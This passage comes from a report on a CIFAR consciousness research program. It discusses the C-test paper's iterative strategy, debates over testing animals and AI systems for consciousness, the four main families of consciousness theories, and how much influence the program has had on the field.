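Later in 2024, Brown, Paul and Birch, in *To test the boundaries of consciousness, study animals*, accepted the iterative strategy but wanted it to include a wide range of animals from the first phase of validation. The strategy depends on seeing which tests cluster, and animals offer many tests, many species and different stages of life. Researchers already study whether animals can link two events separated in time, weigh feelings against other information, mentally try out options, and monitor their own uncertainty. They also look for dream-like states, for instance in the changing skin patterns of sleeping octopuses. The earlier 2024 paper mentions almost none of this work.

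Brown and colleagues particularly criticized a grid in the paper showing which tests could be used on which populations. It marked PCI as possibly applicable to AI and to xenobots, which are tiny synthetic organisms built from animal cells, but not to birds. It also rated covert command following as more promising for AI than for monkeys. They took the grid to imply that researchers should study coma patients and AI before most animals, which they called "a massive misstep".

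In their reply, *Animals and the iterative natural kind strategy*, Bayne, Seth and colleagues agreed that leaving animals until last would be a mistake but denied having proposed it. They had grouped our close animal relatives with infants and unresponsive patients as neighbours of the consensus population, and had put AI further away. They said the grid concerned what tests could reveal in each population, not the order of validation. But Brown and colleagues had read the original paper fairly on this point. The grid's caption, which the reply reprints, says that the populations are arranged by "the provisional order of validation suggested here", and the original paper's opening summary puts difficult human cases before animals.

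The reply makes a stronger case for testing populations in some order. Researchers connect rapid-eye-movement sleep with experience only because people woken from it describe dreams, so a test based on such sleep in octopuses rests on human reports. If healthy adults come first because judgements about them are most secure, the same reasoning seems to favour some further populations over others. Brown and colleagues would not give data from AI the same weight as data from animals. But this does not show that a patient in a coma should come before a monkey. The patient is closer to us by species, while the monkey is awake and active, with an undamaged brain. The 2024 paper leaves open how to measure closeness, and until someone settles that, Brown and colleagues have a good practical case for starting work on animals early.

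### If consciousness has more than one basis

Bayne and colleagues regard multiple realisation as perhaps the most pressing objection to their strategy. The same mental state might arise from different underlying features in different kinds of system. Tests refined on humans would then detect the human version but could miss the others, just as someone who had studied flight only in birds might look for feathers and overlook a helicopter.

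The paper offers three answers. The first is that we have to start from agreed cases unless we settle by definition what counts as conscious. This is a persuasive reason to begin there, but it doesn't show how far the method can be extended. The second is that nobody has yet found evidence that consciousness involves more than one natural kind, so we can leave the worry for later. This is weaker, because a method tuned to human consciousness would be unlikely to find such evidence. The third is that complexity measures such as PCI have worked across sleep, anaesthesia, hallucinatory states and coma. These successes were all in human brains.

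The objection therefore limits the strategy without ruling it out. If researchers identify the feature that underlies consciousness in humans and then find it in another system, they have a reason to think that system is conscious, but they can conclude little from its absence in a system built differently.

*How to discover the natural kind of consciousness under population shifts*, a recent preprint, builds on the strategy but argues that the strategy's abstract form does not specify how much a result in one population should change beliefs about a very different one. It proposes that researchers state explicitly how similar the two populations are in several respects, such as body, internal organisation and way of learning, and use those judgements to determine how much to update. This would make disagreements easier to locate, but researchers would still have to decide which similarities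 matter for consciousness.

Bayne (2026) has since raised a deeper doubt in *What if 'consciousness' isn't real?*, suggesting that the term may not belong in science because it may group things that have no common nature or separate things that share one. He cites the philosopher Kathleen Wilkes's 1988 argument that ancient Greek, Mandarin and Croatian have no synonym for phenomenal consciousness, but grants that this settles nothing, since those languages had no word for quarks either. If Bayne's doubt is correct, the tests would have no single underlying feature to converge on. The 2024 paper had already listed this possibility among the objections to its strategy. The strategy could in principle detect the problem, since tests that kept falling into separate clusters would suggest that there is no single kind.

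### Testing AI

Bayne and colleagues put AI systems, organoids and xenobots among the populations furthest from the consensus cases. They think researchers could try a C-test on an AI system before the test is fully validated in humans and animals. At present, though, rational confidence in any such test would be low, and a result would be suggestive at best.

In 2025 Bayne, by then a co-director, co-wrote *Identifying indicators of consciousness in AI systems*, which proposes a more direct method. Researchers derive indicators from neuroscientific theories of consciousness, check whether an AI system has them, and adjust the probability that the system is conscious. This is close to the theory-based strategy that the 2024 paper had ranked below its own, but the two papers are compatible if the indicators only shift probabilities. Researchers can apply this method now, because some influential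 theories have implications for AI that they can investigate, but it does not resolve the disagreement among theories.

In *From cacophony to hierarchy*, Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, including Seth, (2026) try to organise that disagreement. They sort theories by the level of description at which each locates consciousness, from outward behaviour through computation and internal causal structure to the living organism and its relation to its environment. They combine indicators for each level with the credence given to each theory. The scheme bears on multiple realisation. If only the computation matters, a computer could share the basis of human consciousness, but if being a living organism matters, today's AI systems could not share it, even if they converse well.

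The thirteen researchers who wrote the C-test paper do not agree on where to start with AI. In *Three reasons why AI is not conscious and perhaps never will be* (October 2026), Seth, Block and Tononi argued that evidence from neuroscience suggests intelligence alone is not enough for experience. Steve Fleming, a neuroscientist at University College London and one of the thirteen, disputes the presumption that AI is unconscious. In *Unconscious by default* (2026), he finds it equally dubious to say that AI is obviously not conscious and that it probably already is, and he calls for a psychology of these systems. Bayne emphasizes method. He wrote in September 2026 that researchers had made some progress but still did not agree on how to tell whether an organism or a machine is conscious. The 2024 framework cannot settle the disagreement between Seth and Fleming, because it is a procedure for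 revising a prior and does not supply one for AI.

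## The review of theories and the program's wider influence

Two years before the C-test paper, Seth and Bayne (2022) tried to organize the competing theories in *Theories of consciousness*. Both listed the program as an affiliation, Seth already as co-director and Bayne as a fellow. They noted that experiments were not eliminating theories and that new ones kept appearing. Their table lists 22 theories, which they call a selection, and they group the most prominent into four families.

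### What makes a state conscious

The families are easiest to compare using one of the review's examples, binocular rivalry. An experimenter shows a picture of a house to one eye and a picture of a face to the other. The viewer sees the house for a while, then the face, then the house again, although neither picture changes. A theory has to explain why, when the viewer sees the house, the brain's representation of the house is conscious and its representation of the face is not.

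| Family | What makes a state conscious | Part of the cortex it emphasises |
|---|---|---|
| Higher-order theories | The brain represents the state itself, for example by representing that it is seeing a house. | Front |
| Global workspace theories | The brain broadcasts the state's content to many systems at once, such as those for memory, attention and speech. | Widespread, especially the front |
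| Integrated information theory | The state belongs to a set of elements with a maximum of integrated information, roughly the information that the set generates as a whole beyond what its parts generate separately. | Back |
| Re-entry and predictive processing | Signals return from later stages of processing to earlier ones, and in predictive processing they carry the brain's best guess about the causes of its sensory input. | Sensory areas, in one prominent re-entry theory |

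Predictive processing also explains why the picture switches. While the brain's best guess is "house", signals from the face do not fit it, so they build up as error. Eventually the brain changes its guess to "face", and the signals from the house become the error.

The theories don't all explain the same thing, so two that look like rivals may address different questions. Global workspace theories address why seeing a house is a conscious experience, but don't directly explain why it feels different from seeing a face. Integrated information theory addresses both questions but explains comparatively little about attention, learning or memory. Predictive processing began as a general account of how the brain works, and its supporters disagree about how it relates to consciousness.

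### How to compare the theories

Seth and Bayne think a theory will win gradually, by explaining more of the evidence than its rivals and fitting well with successful theories in neighbouring fields. They do not expect a single experiment to decide between the theories.

Some evidence separates the theories less than it first appears to. Researchers generally agree that the cerebellum, at the base of the brain, is neither necessary nor sufficient for consciousness. Supporters of integrated information theory attribute this to the cerebellum's structure, which is poor at integrating information, while a workspace theorist can attribute it to the lack of a global workspace and a re-entry theorist to the lack of rich feedback. Integrated information theory also inspired PCI, but PCI does not measure integrated information itself, which nobody can calculate for a whole brain. Its results are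 also compatible with the other theories.

Theorists disagree more about the front of the brain. Many imaging studies have found activity there when people consciously perceive something, which higher-order and workspace theorists cite as support. Their opponents reply that the activity may come from reporting the experience. The activity does tend to diminish when experimenters do not ask for a report. More scans may not end this dispute, because the two sides disagree about whether a person could have an experience that they were unable to report or use. Testing whether the back of the cortex is enough for consciousness by itself is also hard, because researchers would need the person's report to confirm the experience, and reporting requires the front.

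The theories can also be compared on the timing of conscious perception. Some researchers place it between 120 and 200 milliseconds after a stimulus appears, which fits integrated information theory and re-entry theories. Others place it at roughly 250 to 400 milliseconds, which fits higher-order and workspace theories.

Seth and Bayne think that new predictions may be the most powerful evidence. Integrated information theory makes the odd prediction that a silent neuron may contribute to visual experience if it could still fire, but a disabled neuron would not, even though the activity is the same in both cases. The other theories do not readily imply this. Researchers might be able to test it in animals with optogenetics, a technique for controlling selected neurons with light.

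Seth and Bayne end the review by saying that the field needs more precise theories, theories that cover more than perception in awake adults, and trustworthy measures of consciousness. They concluded that researchers could not validate a measure by relying only on people's introspection or only on a contested theory. The iterative strategy in the C-test paper, which they wrote with eleven others, is an attempt to find another way to validate measures.

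### Whether to look for one theory

Seth and Bayne think consciousness science should mainly aim for a theory validated by evidence. *Against the Search for a General Theory of Consciousness* (Ludwig, 2025) argues that no general theory is attainable. Such a theory would have to identify features that only conscious states have and that together cover every possible case, and Ludwig offers counterexamples to the leading candidates. Infants seem to experience colour without broadcasting it or representing their own perception of it. Adults can recite random syllables while searching a picture for a target, and Ludwig regards both activities as conscious but not integrated, because each interferes with the other.

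Neither example is decisive. A workspace theorist can deny that infants without a workspace experience colour, or argue that infants have a simple workspace. Two activities that interfere must affect each other somewhere, so interference is doubtful evidence that they are unintegrated.

Ludwig's alternative is more persuasive than the counterexamples. Researchers would treat each theory's central feature as a marker of consciousness only in a limited range of systems. Like the iterative strategy, this approach can proceed without an agreed theory, but the iterative strategy assumes that good tests will converge on one natural kind, whereas Ludwig expects the variety to remain. Researchers can start collecting and comparing markers without knowing which view is right, so the objection counts more against the review's final goal than against the work it recommends now.

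### Evidence of influence

The C-test paper by Bayne and colleagues had 55 citations in Scopus, a database of academic publications, almost two years after it went online, according to a copy of the Weizmann Institute's research portal from 9 March 2026. These citations show that other researchers noticed the paper, but not that they adopted its ideas. Ludwig, for instance, cites the paper when describing what consciousness researchers want to understand, and cites the 2022 review as an example of the search for a general theory.

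A few papers engage with the framework much more closely, including Brown and colleagues' argument about animals and the preprint on population shifts, which addresses the main difficulty in applying human tests to AI. The 2025 paper on indicators of consciousness in AI is weaker evidence of uptake because Bayne co-wrote it.

Other members have tried to influence the field's priorities more directly. In *Consciousness science*, Cleeremans, Mudrik and Seth (2025) reviewed where the field stands and where it should go. All three list the program as an affiliation, and Mudrik and Seth were co-directors by then, but Bayne is not an author. They describe an "uneasy stasis" and cite a recent survey that found more than 200 approaches to explaining consciousness. They also cite an analysis by Yaron and colleagues, which found that only 15% of experiments challenged a theory, 35% were designed to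 test theoretical predictions, and 7% tested more than one theory.

Cleeremans and colleagues recommend larger studies across several laboratories, more natural experiments and more attention to what experiences are like. They name a test for consciousness as a key development. They also favour adversarial collaborations, in which supporters of rival theories design an experiment together and agree beforehand which results would count against each theory. Mudrik had already co-written a 2021 article about one such collaboration, between workspace and integrated information theorists. The 2025 article shows what these members want the field to do, but showing that they had set its agenda would require evidence that laboratories or funders changed their plans because of the article.

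The program also trains younger researchers. Templeton World Charity Foundation awarded CIFAR $1,091,815 for five winter schools on the neuroscience of consciousness, one each December from 2022 to 2026. The plan was for about 40 senior graduate students and postdoctoral researchers to attend each four-day school. They would hear lectures, work in groups on tasks such as developing an experiment, and learn about grant writing and careers.

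The first school under the grant was due to take place in Cancun, Mexico. Do (2022), in *Fresh perspectives on the science of consciousness*, named three of the program's Global Scholars, Sahba Besharati, Michael Cohen and Adeel Razi, as the school's leaders, with support from Owen and Seth. Razi later co-wrote the C-test paper. Bayne, who was not yet co-director, was not among the organisers Do named. The schools' effect on the field depends on what the people who attended went on to do, which the number of places does not measure.

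In its own impact report for 2024–2025, CIFAR presents the C-test work as one of the year's breakthroughs and writes that members "launched a global study to redefine how we detect consciousness". That description is generous, because the work is a review article. CIFAR also writes that the work could transform medical care and reshape the oversight of AI, but names no hospital or regulator that has used it.

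The report's most impressive figures cover all of CIFAR. For example, other researchers cited the work of CIFAR's members 3.6 times as often as the global average in their fields between 1996 and 2023. CIFAR recruits people who are already successful, so some of that difference would exist without CIFAR.

### How much to credit to the program

Most members already had laboratories, grants and research interests when they joined. Massimini's group published PCI in 2013, a year before CIFAR founded the program. Bayne's book on the unity of consciousness came out in 2010, and the 2022 review uses unity as one of its standards for comparing theories. Seth also had a large European grant when he co-wrote the review. Its acknowledgements identify both authors as fellows of the program but do not explain what the program contributed. The C-test paper more explicitly acknowledges the program's support,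 but its authors might have written it without that support.

Bayne's work on infants is a useful comparison because he did much of it with other collaborators. In October 2023 he, Joel Frohlich and three others published "Consciousness in the Cradle", a review arguing that some form of conscious experience is probably present by birth. Frohlich's article about the review, *New research sheds fresh light on the mystery of infant consciousness*, credits an international team and does not mention CIFAR. The June 2026 entry *Infant Consciousness* in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science cites the review among recent ones that synthesize research in the field.

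Another of Bayne's 2023 papers on infants, *Not with a "zap" but with a "beep"* (Frohlich, Bayne and colleagues), does list the program among his affiliations, though this does not show that the program prompted the work. The paper proposed adapting PCI for infants by using sounds, flashes or smells in place of the magnetic pulse.

A follow-up, *Markers of consciousness in infants* (2024), has more informative acknowledgements. Frohlich and Bayne thank CIFAR for supporting Bayne, but credit funding from Monash's Arts Faculty with making their collaboration easier.

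The infant work also complicates the history of the C-test paper's main idea because, like the iterative strategy, it relies on agreement among several markers rather than on one theory. Bayne and his collaborators had proposed looking for a cluster of markers, all validated in adults, that emerge at about the same age. Frohlich and Bayne point to brain networks that are present at birth, newborns' responses to changes in a pattern of sounds, and the way five-month-olds combine heard and seen speech. They conclude that consciousness is probably in place by five months, if not earlier.

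"Consciousness in the Cradle" appeared five months before the C-test paper went online, so Bayne was also developing such ideas with people other than the program's thirteen authors. But the islands paper had already proposed a similar step-by-step strategy in 2020, and ideas could have passed between the two groups in either direction. The islands work is the clearest case for the program's influence, because Bayne traced it to a particular meeting.

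The renewal panels and ISED's public evaluation are the outside assessments that come closest to an independent evaluation, but the panels advise CIFAR, and ISED's evaluation covers CIFAR as a whole. A better test would compare the four winning groups from the 2013 competition with the three losing finalists, whose members had also wanted to work together. If the winners' members later wrote many more papers with new collaborators, that would be better evidence of what CIFAR adds than a citation count.
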